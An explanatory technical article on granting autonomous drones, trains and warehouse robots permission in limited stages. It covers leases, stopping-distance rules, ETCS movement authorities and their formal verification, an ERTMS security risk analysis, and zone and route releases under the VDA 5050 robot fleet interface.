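# Incremental Authorisation and Bounded Delegation for Autonomous Drones and Mobile Robots

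## What a limited grant of authority contains

Under incremental authorisation, an autonomous vehicle receives permission for its mission in stages. A controller, which may be a person, a signalling centre or software, permits the vehicle to travel a set distance, fly below a set height or use a camera for a set number of minutes. As the vehicle nears the end of that permission, the controller makes a check and either issues or withholds the next one. Trains are the oldest example. Warehouse robots, drones, spacecraft and robotaxis now work under similar arrangements, with very different distances and delays.

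A grant is a permission to move or act within stated limits. Its limit of authority is the point, boundary or time beyond which the vehicle has no permission to continue. A gate is a planned point in the mission where the next stage needs a new grant. The confirmation is the check that must succeed before the controller issues that grant. The delegation is bounded in the sense that the vehicle steers and avoids obstacles by itself within the limits of a grant.

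A delivery drone has to carry a parcel 6 km across a town. Before take-off, its software computes and stores the whole route, from the depot along a canal, over a railway yard and down to a customer's garden. The controller has granted permission to fly only the first 1,500 m, a quarter of the route, as far as the edge of the yard.

### Plan, permission and safety

Some systems mark in every message which part of a planned route the robot has permission to drive. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a protocol specification from the German car industry association VDA, divides a robot's route into a "base", which the robot may drive, and a "horizon", which is currently planned to follow it. The fleet software can change or delete the horizon with any update. The robot must stop at the end of the base if nothing more arrives.

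Human pilots work with the same division. A crew files a flight plan, and air traffic control then issues a clearance, which is the actual permission. *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, in the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, warns that the conditions of a clearance may differ from the filed plan and tells pilots to write the clearance down.

Permission is also separate from safety. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes an indoor delivery robot that is authorised to take a package to Room 101 but drives to Room 103 instead. It hits nothing and stays within the speed limit, so a monitor that checks only for physical hazards may allow the trip. Such a monitor might also allow the drone to cross into the railway yard on a clear morning with nothing else in the air.

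A drone can also have permission to do something unsafe. Suppose a builder puts up a crane beside the canal an hour after the controller checked the corridor. The drone's permission still covers the airspace that the jib now occupies. Under the FAA rules, a clearance does not authorise unsafe operation, and a pilot who thinks a clearance would endanger the aircraft must ask for an amended one. VDA likewise states that its protocol is not a safety standard, so the release of a stretch of aisle does not guarantee that the aisle is empty.

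Chepuri and Srivastava define safety and authorisation as separate functions. The safety function takes the state of the world and a proposed action, and returns yes or no. The authorisation function takes the state and the time, and returns the set of actions that the mission permits. The robot acts only when a proposed action passes both tests. Only the authorisation function depends on time, so a drone hovering at the edge of the yard can lose its authority at 14:10 although nothing physical has changed. A robot that never moves would rarely fail either test, so Chepuri and Srivastava treat useful progress as a separate question.

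A planner's confidence in its route does not show that the route is authorised. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) argues that, for learned robot controllers, a high probability under the model does not imply authorisation, because the model's picture of the world may be stale or wrong. Its author heads a company in this field and has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless.

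### The parts of a grant

A usable grant has six parts. The table fills them in for the drone's first stage.

| Part | What it fixes | The drone's first grant | Where enforcement sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | Where the vehicle may be | A corridor 100 m wide from the depot to the edge of the yard | Both: the controller withholds the next stretch, the vehicle stops at the end of this one |
| Limits | Speed, height, equipment use | At most 15 m/s and 60 m above ground, camera off | On the vehicle |
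| Expiry | When the permission lapses | 14:10 | Both, each by its own clock |
| Condition for renewal | The check before the next grant | Airspace over the yard empty, battery sufficient | At the controller, partly on data from the vehicle |
| Revocation | How the controller may withdraw the grant early | By radio message at any time | The controller sends it, the vehicle must carry it out |
| Fallback | What the vehicle does without further authority | Hover for two minutes, then return to the depot | On the vehicle |

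A grant must also identify the vehicle and the issuer, or another vehicle could use it. The mission record that Chepuri and Srivastava propose has thirteen fields, including the robot's identity, the issuer, the permitted regions, numeric limits and an expiry time. The operator signs the record so that any later change can be detected. No field specifies what the robot should do when time runs out. This matters little for an indoor robot that can stand still, but an aircraft needs that instruction before it takes off.

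The controller's strongest power is to withhold further authority. It can refuse the next 1,500 m without the vehicle's cooperation, though it still needs the vehicle to stop. It has much less power over speed and height. From a kilometre away, it can compare position reports with the grant, a practice known as conformance monitoring, but a report shows a breach only after it has happened. The vehicle's own software should therefore enforce speed and height limits, preferably through a simple monitor that can override the main flight controller.

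Expiry can end a permission without any message. A grant that lapses at a set time unless renewed is called a lease, a term that Gray and Cheriton introduced for computer file systems in *Leases* (1989). Their file server lets a workstation keep a copy of a file for, say, ten seconds, and does not change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits until the ten seconds have passed and then changes the file without that approval.

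That inference is weaker for vehicles. A workstation stops using its copy of a file when the lease lapses, but a drone is still in the air when its lease lapses, and the controller cannot give the corridor to another aircraft until the fallback has had time to move the drone out of it. The example grant allows for this delay. A drone that leaves at 14:00 takes 100 seconds to reach the yard, hovers for at most two minutes and takes another 100 seconds to fly back, so it is over the depot by shortly after 14:05, with or without a radio link.

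Both sides must also agree on when the lease expires. Gray and Cheriton calculate the holder's usable term as the issued term minus the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. If a 30-second lease takes half a second to arrive and the clocks may differ by one second, the holder can use it for 28.5 seconds. A slow clock on the vehicle or a fast clock at the controller is dangerous because it leaves the vehicle acting on a lease that has already expired by the controller's clock. The opposite faults only cause extra messages. If the clocks disagree by an unknown amount but run at nearly the same rate, the controller can send a duration instead of an end time.

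Revocation is the least dependable part of a grant, because it needs a working link when something has gone wrong. VDA's rules account for this weakness. When fleet software withdraws a robot's permission to enter a zone, it must keep treating the permission as valid until the robot acknowledges the withdrawal.

Revocation can also be slow by design. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a proposal for coordinating several robots, lists repeated failures, the end of a task and a human override among the grounds for revocation. Revocation takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt an action already under way. The delay is trivial for "close the gripper", but a drone told to "fly to the edge of the yard" could keep flying for up to 100 seconds after revocation. A designer who adopts this rule for a vehicle therefore has to keep each action short.

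### The stopping rule

A vehicle must be able to stop before its limit of authority, so the authorised distance ahead of it must never fall below the distance it needs to stop. Let v be its speed, t its reaction time and b its braking deceleration. During the reaction time the vehicle keeps its speed and covers v·t. It then slows at the constant rate b, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, and covers v²/(2b). The rule is therefore:

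remaining authorised distance ≥ v·t + v²/(2b) + margin

The margin covers what the formula leaves out, mainly position error, wind, and brakes that perform below specification. The examples below omit it.

The drone flies at 15 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s². It travels 7.5 m before it starts to brake and 37.5 m while braking, so it needs 45 m to stop. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 s and braking of 1 m/s², travels 1.5 m and then 1.1 m, so it needs about 2.6 m. Braking accounts for five sixths of the drone's stopping distance, so faster software would shorten that distance only slightly at this speed, whereas the robot covers more than half of its stopping distance while reacting.

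The same formula applies to obstacles. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s, with a latency of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, needs 0.95 m to stop. If something blocks its view and only 0.8 m is reliably clear, it must not continue at that speed. A vehicle under a limited grant must be able to stop before the nearest obstacle or its limit of authority, whichever is closer.

The rule can also be solved for speed, which gives a limit that falls as the vehicle approaches a gate. With a distance d left, the highest permissible speed is b·(√(t² + 2d/b) − t). For the drone, 20 m of remaining authority allows about 9.6 m/s. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) notes that computing speed, as well as mechanics, limits a drone's safe top speed, because a shorter response time leaves more of the available distance for braking.

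A vehicle that obeys only the stopping rule will brake at every gate, because nothing yet has prompted the controller to issue more. To keep its speed, it must send its request early enough for the answer to arrive before braking has to begin. If a renewal takes a time T, the vehicle travels v·T while it waits, and the request must go out when the remaining distance is:

v·T + v·t + v²/(2b) + margin

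With a renewal time of 10 s, the drone travels 150 m while it waits, so it must request renewal with 195 m left. T must include all the time between request and answer, and a human decision can take up most of it. If a person needs a minute to look at a camera picture and approve, the drone must send the request 945 m before the limit, or 555 m into a 1,500 m segment. Requesting earlier keeps the drone moving smoothly but makes the confirmation older when it reaches the gate. Here the picture is about a minute old by then, which may be too old over a busy railway yard.

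If the answer comes later than planned, the vehicle brakes. This is safe but loses time. A drone that slows from 15 m/s to a standstill and accelerates back to 15 m/s, both at 3 m/s², loses 5 seconds compared with steady flight, plus any time spent waiting. The VDA protocol lets a robot flag that its base is running short, with the stated purpose of preventing unnecessary braking.

An air traffic control clearance may end at a fix, a defined point short of the destination. When no delay is expected, controllers are to issue the onward clearance at least five minutes before the aircraft reaches the fix, whenever possible, under the FAA manual. A pilot who is three minutes or less from the fix without an onward clearance is to start slowing down. The two minutes between these limits allow for a late clearance.

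When a grant ends at a set time rather than a place, the same reasoning applies, but in seconds. The drone needs 0.5 s to react and 5 s to brake, so if its lease covers 28.5 usable seconds of forward flight, it must begin its stop by the 23-second mark.

### How long a grant should be

A single grant for the whole mission is simple but fits poorly. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which concerns software agents, argues that the authority an agent needs changes with its situation, so a fixed grant is either too small to finish the task or too large for most of it. The drone needs its camera only for landing, but a grant covering the whole flight would leave the camera available over every garden on the way. The paper proposes adjusting authority to need, up to a fixed limit that need cannot raise. For the drone, that limit could be a maximum height that no renewal may change.

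Shorter grants need more frequent renewals, but they limit how far an error can carry the drone. If the controller confirms a stretch by mistake and then loses the radio link, the drone will fly to the end of its grant. If each renewal adds 1,500 m and arrives just before braking would begin, the drone has at most 1,545 m ahead of it, or 103 seconds of flight. With 300 m renewals, it has at most 345 m, or 23 seconds.

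But shorter segments need more renewals. The 6 km flight needs 3 with segments of 1,500 m and 19 with segments of 300 m. Each renewal requires messages and a confirmation, and adds another chance that a late answer will stop the drone. If the drone can have only one request outstanding at a time, each segment must also be at least v·T long, here 150 m, or the next request will fall due before the last answer has arrived. With segments of 100 m and a renewal time of 10 s, the drone cannot average more than 10 m/s, however fast it can fly.

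The number of renewals saved by lengthening a grant falls quickly as grants get longer. Going from 300 m to 600 m removes ten renewals from the flight, while going from 1,500 m to 3,000 m removes only two and adds 1,500 m to how far the drone can fly on an error. Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern in their file system. With no sharing between users, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of its level with no lease, and total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never ends. The ten-second figure doesn't apply to drones, but the pattern should carry over, because when a fixed amount of activity is divided into longer pieces, most of the benefit comes from the first modest lengthening.

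Long grants also keep others from using what the holder is not using. Gray and Cheriton call it false sharing when a lease blocks another user although its holder is not using the file. Similarly, a drone that holds 6 km of corridor keeps other aircraft out of the last kilometre while it crosses the first five.

Segments need not be equal. The lease paper suggests choosing each term by how a file is used, with a term of zero for files that many users keep changing. A controller could similarly grant the quiet canal in one segment and the railway yard in several. Each gate should provide something new to check. An automatic renewal based on no new evidence still limits how far the drone can go after a lost link, but it catches no mistakes. If a person confirms renewals, adding gates also adds decisions that the person could get wrong.

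### Where a vehicle can wait

The stopping rule works only if stopping is harmless. A vehicle without a further grant needs a safe waiting state until an answer comes, and the options depend on the machine.

A ground robot can stop and hold its position with its brakes, using little energy. The remaining problem is usually where it has stopped, since a robot in a fire exit or across a junction is a hazard or at least an obstruction. VDA therefore lets the designer of a controlled zone choose whether a robot whose permission ends inside the zone should stop, continue along its path, or leave. If the designer doesn't choose, the robot stops and reports an error.

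A multirotor drone can stop in the air. The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes a hold mode in which such a drone hovers at its current position and height. Hovering drains the battery, so the drone can wait only for a limited time, even if the controller sets no limit, and it must arrive at the gate with enough energy to wait and then retreat. The controller must also keep the corridor back to the depot reserved for as long as the drone might need to retreat, so it cannot release the airspace behind the drone as the drone advances.

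A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay up, so in PX4's *Hold Mode (Fixed-Wing)* it circles a point at constant height. The size of its turn therefore replaces the braking term in the stopping rule. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the turn radius is about 40 m. An aircraft that reacts in 0.5 s and turns at once needs about 48 m of authorised space ahead, close to the multirotor's 45 m, but it also needs 80 m to one side. The 100 m corridor extends only 50 m on either side of its centre line, so a fixed-wing drone could not wait there without leaving its grant. The controller would have to widen the corridor at the gate. The CAA, the British aviation regulator, likewise notes that a fixed-wing drone's turn radius may partly determine its contingency volume, the extra airspace around the planned flight in which the aircraft can recover from trouble.

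In crewed aviation, the waiting place is part of the permission. FAA's *Section 6. Holding Aircraft*, the order that controllers follow, normally requires a controller who clears an aircraft to a fix short of its destination and expects a delay to issue holding instructions and a time when the pilot can expect further clearance. Under the FAA manual, a pilot who can't get those instructions because the radio is congested circles in a standard pattern at the fix, and controllers protect the aircraft's altitude there.

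A default software setting can undo such an arrangement. An older version of the PX4 documentation includes a minimum height for holding, and an aircraft below that height climbs to it first. If a drone's grant set a lower ceiling, this climb would break the grant. Circling depends on a position estimate from satellite navigation or an equivalent source, and PX4 triggers a failsafe if a flying vehicle loses that estimate. The fallback for a fixed-wing drone therefore needs a second step, such as a controlled descent over ground where it can do little damage.

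## Railway movement authorities

The European Train Control System (ETCS) gives each train permission to run as far as a stated point on the line, and brakes the train automatically if it is about to pass that point. ETCS is the signalling part of ERTMS, a wider European standard for managing rail traffic. According to *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026), ERTMS became mandatory for new high-speed lines in the EU in 2002. It now covers the whole network in Belgium and Luxembourg but less than 1% of Germany's.

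Railways call the grant a "movement authority". Its limit is the end of authority, which the European transport workers' federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (ETF, 2019) defines as the location to which the train may move and where its target speed is zero. The controller is a radio block centre, a safety computer that receives position reports from trains and sends them authorities.

The examples below use a train travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and authorised to travel as far as the 5,000 m mark of a line. Its brakes slow it at 0.5 m/s², so it needs 1,600 m to stop.

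### From position report to braking

The train's onboard computer measures the distance travelled since the last balise, a transponder fixed to the track at a known place. It reports the train's position, direction and speed by radio. The trackside system uses these reports, and usually detectors in the track, to check that the line ahead is free.

EU-Rail's *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026), a draft from the EU's rail research partnership, sets out this check in detail for a future control system. The system reserves a path for one train if no other train or restriction conflicts with it. It then decides how far along that path the train may go, which may be only part of it. It keeps a "risk buffer" clear beyond that point in case the brakes perform worse than expected or the train in front rolls back. It also looks for side tracks from which a stray vehicle could hit the train,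 and relies on points or derailers to close them off.

The radio block centre then sends the movement authority, and the onboard computer calculates a braking curve from it. ERA (2023), the EU's railway agency, defines this curve as a prediction of how speed will fall with distance, based on a model of the train's brakes and the track ahead. The example train may travel at 30 m/s with 900 m left, 20 m/s with 400 m left and 10 m/s with 100 m left. ETCS can apply the brakes, but only a driver or a separate automatic driving system can apply power, and either may choose any speed below the curve.

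In normal running, the track ahead clears and the radio block centre extends the authority before the train has to slow. If an extension takes 15 seconds to arrive, the example train covers 600 m in that time, so it must request the extension at least 2,200 m before the end of its authority. If no extension comes, the train brakes and stops within its authority. If it passes the end anyway, ETCS "trips" it by applying the emergency brakes, which nobody can release until the train has stopped.

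### Timers and lost radio contact

A movement authority normally ends at a place, but parts of it can also expire. According to ERA's *Section timer*, a section of the authority stops being available when its timer reaches a value set by the trackside equipment, which shortens the authority. This lets the railway recover, for example, a route through a station that a delayed train has not yet reached.

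As with the drone's lease, expiry alone does not clear the space. If the timer runs out when the example train is 500 m from the section, the train can't stop in time, so the trackside system must keep the section reserved for it.

A separate timer measures how long the train has been out of radio contact. Darowski and colleagues explain that the train either brakes when contact is lost or does nothing, depending on how the railway has configured it. The risk of doing nothing is limited because the train must still stop at the end of the authority it already holds. Suppose the example train loses contact at the 1,000 m mark. If it does nothing, it can continue to the 5,000 m mark. With a 20-second timer followed by braking, it travels 800 m before the brakes come on and 1,600 m after, and stops at 3,400 m.

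The earlier stop matters if a danger arises between those two points, because no emergency message can reach the train. A short timer limits this risk, but it also stops trains wherever radio contact is lost for more than 20 seconds.

### Taking an authority back

Darowski and colleagues summarise the ETCS rule: the railway can extend an authority but not revoke it, and can shorten it only cooperatively. The reason is mostly physical. Suppose the example train has reached the 3,000 m mark when a signaller wants to move the end of its authority from 5,000 m to 4,000 m. The train needs 1,600 m to stop but has only 1,000 m, so even under full braking it would pass the new end at about 24 m/s (88 km/h). The signaller could instead move the end to 4,800 m, which would leave the train 1,800 m to stop.

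In cooperative shortening, the radio block centre proposes an earlier end point for a train's movement authority, and the onboard computer checks whether the train can still keep within it. If it can, the computer accepts and the centre may assign the freed track to another train. If it can't, the existing authority remains in force. The centre must treat the track as still assigned to the train until it receives an acceptance, as under VDA's rule for withdrawn zone permissions. VDA also bars fleet software from changing any part of a route that the software has already released to a robot.

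*Overall ETCS* (2024), an engineering guideline from the ERTMS Users Group, an association of railway companies, covers cooperative shortening and two stronger measures for emergencies, conditional and unconditional stops. A conditional emergency stop specifies a location, and a train that has already passed it ignores the message. An unconditional emergency stop makes the train brake at once, wherever it is.

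A signaller can also shorten a movement authority without the train's agreement. EU-Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller* (2026), a working draft, describes this for dangers that the control system can't detect, such as a rockfall reported by telephone. The signaller may choose any point between the front of the train and the current end of authority. If the point is close, the emergency brakes may come on, and if the train has already passed it, the train trips. Under the draft, commands should avoid forced emergency braking or keep it to a minimum, and there should be as few different commands as possible, to prevent mistakes.

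The ban on revocation limits what the controller may assume. The controller can order a train to stop short, but it can't give the track to another train based on that order alone.

An emergency stop does not shorten the braking distance either, so the example train still could not stop before a rock 1,000 m ahead. The message works only on trains with a live radio link and under ETCS supervision, so the signaller has to warn the drivers of other trains directly. When the danger covers an area, EU-Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) describes how the signaller creates an emergency area and stops selected trains, some of which may already be inside it.

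### Fixed and moving blocks

Railways have traditionally kept trains apart by dividing the line into fixed blocks, normally with no more than one train in each. Suppose the blocks are 2,500 m long and the rear of the train in front is at the 7,000 m mark. That train occupies the block from 5,000 m to 7,500 m, so the following train's authority ends at 5,000 m. Once the rear of the train in front passes 7,500 m, the authority can grow by 2,500 m in one step.

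With moving blocks, an authority can end anywhere. If the risk buffer is 100 m, the following train could immediately have authority to 6,900 m, and this limit could move forward each time the train in front reports progress. Trains can then run closer together, and the railway needs fewer detectors in the track.

Old position reports are fairly harmless in this scheme. Trains do not reverse without special clearance, so a ten-second-old report places the rear of the train further back than it now is, and the following train gets less track than is actually free. The exceptions are trains that roll back or split. If the last wagons detach, the front keeps reporting progress while the wagons stand on track that the system may treat as free. Moving blocks therefore require each train to confirm that it is still complete.

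The ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (2026) sets out the principles of a compromise that keeps some trackside detectors and uses trains' position reports to divide the long sections between detectors into shorter virtual ones. A train that cannot confirm that it is complete can still use the line, but it blocks a longer stretch of track.

Moving blocks also make it harder to choose where trains wait. The designer of a fixed-block line chooses every possible stopping point in advance. A moving authority could end in a tunnel, on a level crossing, at a junction, or where an electric train would stop with its current collector under an unpowered section of wire. *Comparison X2R5 ENG rules and HTD guideline* (ERTMS Users Group, 2023) gives these as examples of places where a project may need to forbid an authority from ending. ETCS can send trains a list of "non-stopping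 areas", but the list only informs the driver.

### The proof by Platzer and Quesel

Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues (2010) point out in *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* that the ETCS rules are written in ordinary language and may be highly ambiguous. In *European Train Control System*, Platzer and Quesel (2009) modelled the rules on movement authorities mathematically and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to check whether trains could collide. Their first model followed the informal specification and was unsafe, because it did not specify how early a train must brake or which new authorities the radio block centre may send. They then worked out the missing conditions and proved the corrected model safe.

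In the model, a train and a radio block centre act any number of times in any order. Each time it acts, the train chooses an acceleration between full braking, −b, and its maximum, A, then moves for up to ε seconds before it can choose again. It must not accelerate if it is above the recommended speed, and it must brake fully if too little distance remains or an emergency message has arrived. The radio block centre sends either an emergency message or a new authority each time it acts. Because the order is arbitrary, the proof covers every arrival time of a message.

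The central condition applies to a train at position z, moving at speed v, with authority to m. In the form given by Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page about this line of research, it is:

v² ≤ 2b(m − z)

Dividing both sides of this condition by 2b gives the stopping rule from the previous section without the reaction time or the margin. Platzer and Quesel proved that a train can stop in time by braking fully if and only if it satisfies this condition.

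Satisfying the condition now is not enough, because the train may accelerate until its next control cycle. In the worst case it accelerates at A for the whole ε seconds. It then covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε, from which it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the point at which braking must begin:

remaining authority = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(vε + Aε²/2)

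The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second is the distance covered during the cycle, plus the extra braking distance that the added speed requires.

Suppose the example train can accelerate at up to 0.25 m/s² and has a control cycle of 2 s. In one cycle at full acceleration, it covers 80.5 m and reaches 40.5 m/s. It then needs 1,640.25 m to stop, for a total of 1,720.75 m. With authority to 5,000 m, it must start braking by the 3,279 m mark. Under the basic condition alone, it would start braking at 3,400 m and, if it was still accelerating, could overrun the end of its authority by up to 121 m.

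Platzer and Quesel also allowed for wind, friction and similar disturbances of up to u, which reduce the guaranteed braking to b − u and raise the maximum acceleration to A + u. With u at 0.1 m/s², the example train needs 2,151 m, or 430 m more, nearly all of it because of the reduced braking.

When the old and new authorities both end at a standstill, the radio block centre must also not set the new end nearer than the old one, which explains the rule against revocation. The centre lacks reliable data on the train's current position and speed because messages can be late or lost, so it can't determine whether the train could still stop at a nearer point. Cooperative shortening avoids this problem because the train checks whether it can stop. An emergency message also avoids it, because it orders full braking without changing the authority.

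If every train stays within its authority and no two authorities overlap, no trains can collide, so verifying one train and its radio block centre is enough to rule out collisions between any number of trains. KeYmaera completed the main safety proof in about four minutes without human guidance. A second proof showed that a train can reach any point on the line if the centre grants the necessary authorities. This rules out a system that is safe only because its trains never move.

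The result depends on several assumptions. The brakes must always deliver at least b, or b − u. The onboard computer uses the train's exact position and speed, so a real railway must add a margin for measurement error. Messages may arrive late or not at all, but those that arrive must be genuine and satisfy the condition on new authorities. The radio block centre must have the correct position for the rear of each train, and the points must work.

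Later proofs relaxed the assumption about brakes. Symbolaris lists a 2017 proof that accounts for the time air pressure takes to spread along a train's brake pipe, and a 2022 proof for American freight trains that also accounts for slopes, curves and rolling resistance.

### Forged, blocked and late messages

Darowski and colleagues examined what could happen if messages are not genuine. They built a model of ERTMS from its published specifications, including the equipment on trains and beside the track, radio links and cryptographic key management. They grouped the data into 37 functions, such as movement authority and emergency stop, and rated the worst damage an attacker could cause by reading, falsifying or blocking each one. They then estimated how hard each attack would be, including multi-step attacks, and combined difficulty and damage into a risk level.

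A falsified movement authority could send a train into an occupied block and cause a fatal collision. In the ratings, a blocked authority causes serious delay but no safety damage, because a train without an extension stops. A delayed extension should have the same kind of effect, since Platzer and Quesel's proof holds for any arrival time. A blocked emergency stop, however, gets the highest rating for safety damage, because the train needs that message in order to stop.

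With only the mandatory protections in place, the analysis found 191 risks, 68 of them very high. The main weaknesses are that balise data carries no proof of origin and that GSM-R, the current railway radio network, uses outdated encryption. False balise data could shift the train's estimate of its position, so that the train passes the end of its authority while its computer places it short of that point.

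The table shows how many very high risks remain under stronger protection. In ETCS level 2, trains receive movement authorities by radio and use balises mainly to determine their position, while older levels rely on balises for much more.

| Protection | Very high risks, all ETCS levels | Very high risks, level 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory measures | 68 | 35 |
| Plus optional ERTMS measures and the planned 5G-based radio | 48 | 25 |
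| Plus further measures proposed by Darowski and colleagues | 27 | 9 |

The remaining nine all involve jamming or flooding a link, which can halt traffic but should not cause collisions. In 2023, an attack of this kind stopped trains in Poland when someone broadcast a stop command over the radio. The optional measures often turn a possible accident into a delay, for instance by making the train brake when radio contact fails.

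The totals are rough, and the ranking of weaknesses is more dependable. Darowski and colleagues worked from documents and did not test equipment, and they counted a threat once for each route an attacker could use. They note that their method often leaves the risk level unchanged when a measure turns an accident into a delay.

### Track, brakes and exclusive use

A train's position on its route is a single number, and so is the end of its authority. A drone can also leave its corridor sideways, upwards or downwards, so the stopping condition has to hold in every direction. Old position reports are more dangerous for drones than for trains. A ten-second-old report from a train errs on the safe side, but a drone flying at 15 m/s may since have moved up to 150 m in any direction. Its controller has to keep that whole volume clear or obtain fresher reports.

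A railway also has good braking figures, because it can measure each train's brakes and weight and survey the gradients in advance. A drone's braking varies with its load and the wind, and a gust can change it within seconds. If the deceleration of the drone in the previous section fell from 3 to 2 m/s², its braking distance from 15 m/s would grow from 37.5 m to about 56 m. A wet floor can similarly lengthen a mobile robot's braking distance.

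The largest difference between railways and drone or robot systems is that trains have nearly exclusive use of the line. The proof that trains can't collide requires everything on the line to hold an authority, and railways come close to this with fences, locked points and track detectors. They still need emergency stops for rocks and people on the track. In a warehouse, workers walk across the aisles, and low airspace contains birds and aircraft that no controller has authorised. In both settings, a grant can separate only the vehicles that take part in the system, so each vehicle needs its own sensors to avoid everything else.

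## Factory and warehouse robots under VDA 5050

VDA 5050 is an open interface that lets one fleet control system direct mobile robots from different manufacturers. VDA publishes it with VDMA, the German engineering association. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) leads its technical development. Version 3.0.0 dates from March 2026. According to VDA (2026), it is the first version to take account of robots that plan their own paths.

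The controller is the fleet control software, which holds a map of the site as a graph, with places as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Fleet control sends each robot an order listing the nodes and edges to travel in sequence. The robot reports its progress and any errors when something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. All messages pass over a wireless network through a server called a broker.

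### Extending a route

In VDA's worked example, a robot receives an order with nodes f, d, g, b and h. Fleet control has released f, d and g and the two edges between them, so these form the base. Nodes b and h form the horizon. The last node of the base, g, is the "decision point", where the robot must stop if it has received nothing more. Fleet control can't release anything beyond an unreleased edge, so the base is always one unbroken stretch.

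While the robot drives towards g, fleet control sends an update. It lists g, b and h as released and adds a new node, i, as the horizon. This moves the limit of authority from g to h.

The update must begin at g so that the robot can check that the new stretch joins the one it already has. If this first update gets lost and fleet control then sends a second one that begins at h, the robot rejects the second update and stops at g, because its base still ends there. Each update also has a number. A robot ignores an exact repeat of its current update and rejects any update with a lower number, so fleet control can safely resend an update if it isn't sure the first copy arrived.

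A robot may not drive into the horizon, but may use the horizon to prepare. For example, a forklift can start raising its forks for a pallet when fleet control has not yet released the node where the pallet is. A designer who wants a gate to cover equipment as well as movement therefore has to restrict the equipment separately.

Under VDA 5050, fleet control should extend the base before the robot reaches the decision point, if traffic allows, but the standard does not specify what fleet control must check first. An order can also include an action called "waitForTrigger", which makes the robot wait until fleet control sends a trigger or, for instance, a worker presses a button on the robot to confirm that a load is secure. If the trigger never comes, fleet control has to cancel the order.

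The base is typically short. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) gives an example of up to 6 m, while the horizon may extend to the goal. The warehouse robot from the first section drives at 1.5 m/s and needs about 2.6 m to stop. With 6 m of base ahead, it can drive for just over 2 seconds before it has to brake, so an extension must arrive within that time.

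### Lost connections and cancelled orders

Orders travel at the "best effort" level of MQTT, the messaging protocol VDA 5050 uses, so they may not arrive. VDA therefore forbids changes to the base and tells fleet control to assume the robot has already driven it.

Without this rule, fleet control might redirect the robot at d to a different node and release g to a second robot. If the first robot never received the message, both would drive to g. Railways restrict changes to a train's movement authority for a similar reason.

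A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last released node. Stopping immediately could leave it in the middle of a junction. The broker detects the loss when the robot's regular signals stop, and notifies fleet control. Fleet control can no longer reach the robot, but it has a record of where the robot should stop.

The disadvantage is that the robot keeps moving while nobody can reach it by radio. The VDA rule has no timer like the one in ETCS, so the length of the base is the main limit. The example robot would take about 5 seconds to finish a 6 m base and about 41 seconds to finish a 60 m base.

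Fleet control can cancel an order with an immediate command. A robot that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, while one that follows fixed lines may continue to the next suitable node. The robot completes any action it cannot interrupt and reports the cancellation as finished only when all movement and actions have stopped.

VDA treats cancellation as unreliable because the command travels over the same network as the order. Fleet control should therefore keep the route reserved until it receives the robot's report. After a cancellation, the robot rejects further updates to the old order, so a delayed update cannot restart the journey. The robot then needs a new order that starts from its current position.

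### Corridors and zones

A line-guided robot may leave its line to avoid an obstacle if the order includes a corridor, which sets how far it may move to the left and right. The limits can apply to the robot's centre or to its outline. If a robot 0.8 m wide may move its centre 0.5 m to the left, its side can reach 0.9 m from the line. Fleet control has to allow for that space when it directs other robots. A robot that detects that it is outside the corridor must stop and report a critical error.

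For robots that plan their own paths, fleet control can define zones on the map. A robot entering a speed-limit zone must already be below the limit when any part of it or its load crosses the boundary. For example, a robot that approaches a 0.5 m/s zone at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² must start braking at least 1 m before the boundary. If several limits apply, the robot obeys the lowest.

A robot needs separate permission to enter a RELEASE zone, even if its base already includes a node inside the zone. The robot sends a request with its own identification number, and fleet control grants, queues or rejects it. If the request is queued, fleet control has received it, but the robot must keep waiting. If no answer arrives in time, the robot must stay out.

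A grant can carry an expiry time, which makes it a lease. Fleet control renews it by sending another answer with the same request number and a later expiry time. Since the expiry is a time of day rather than a duration, the robot's and fleet control's clocks must agree. The robot lists the permission in its status messages while it is in the zone and removes the permission once its whole outline has left.

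In a "coordinated replanning" zone, the robot submits one or more planned paths and may follow only a path that fleet control approves. The table compares these grants.

| Grant | What it allows | When it expires | Whether fleet control can withdraw it | What the robot does when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Driving the released nodes and edges | No time limit | Only by cancelling the order | Stops at the decision point |
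| Corridor that needs approval | Leaving the line within set widths | At a set time, if given | Yes | Stops, or returns to the line |
| RELEASE zone | Entering and crossing the zone | At a set time, if given | Yes | Stops, continues or leaves |
| Coordinated replanning zone | Following an approved path | At a set time, if given | Yes | Stops and makes a new request |

### When a robot loses its release

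A robot that loses its permission before it reaches a RELEASE zone must not enter. If it is already inside, it follows the behaviour that the designer has chosen for that zone:

- **STOP** is the default. It suits a zone where further movement is the danger, for example because workers have started a repair there. The robot then blocks the zone until fleet control gives it permission again or someone removes it.
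- **CONTINUE** suits a junction or a fire door, where a stationary robot would be in the way. Revocation then keeps new robots out but has no effect on those already inside.
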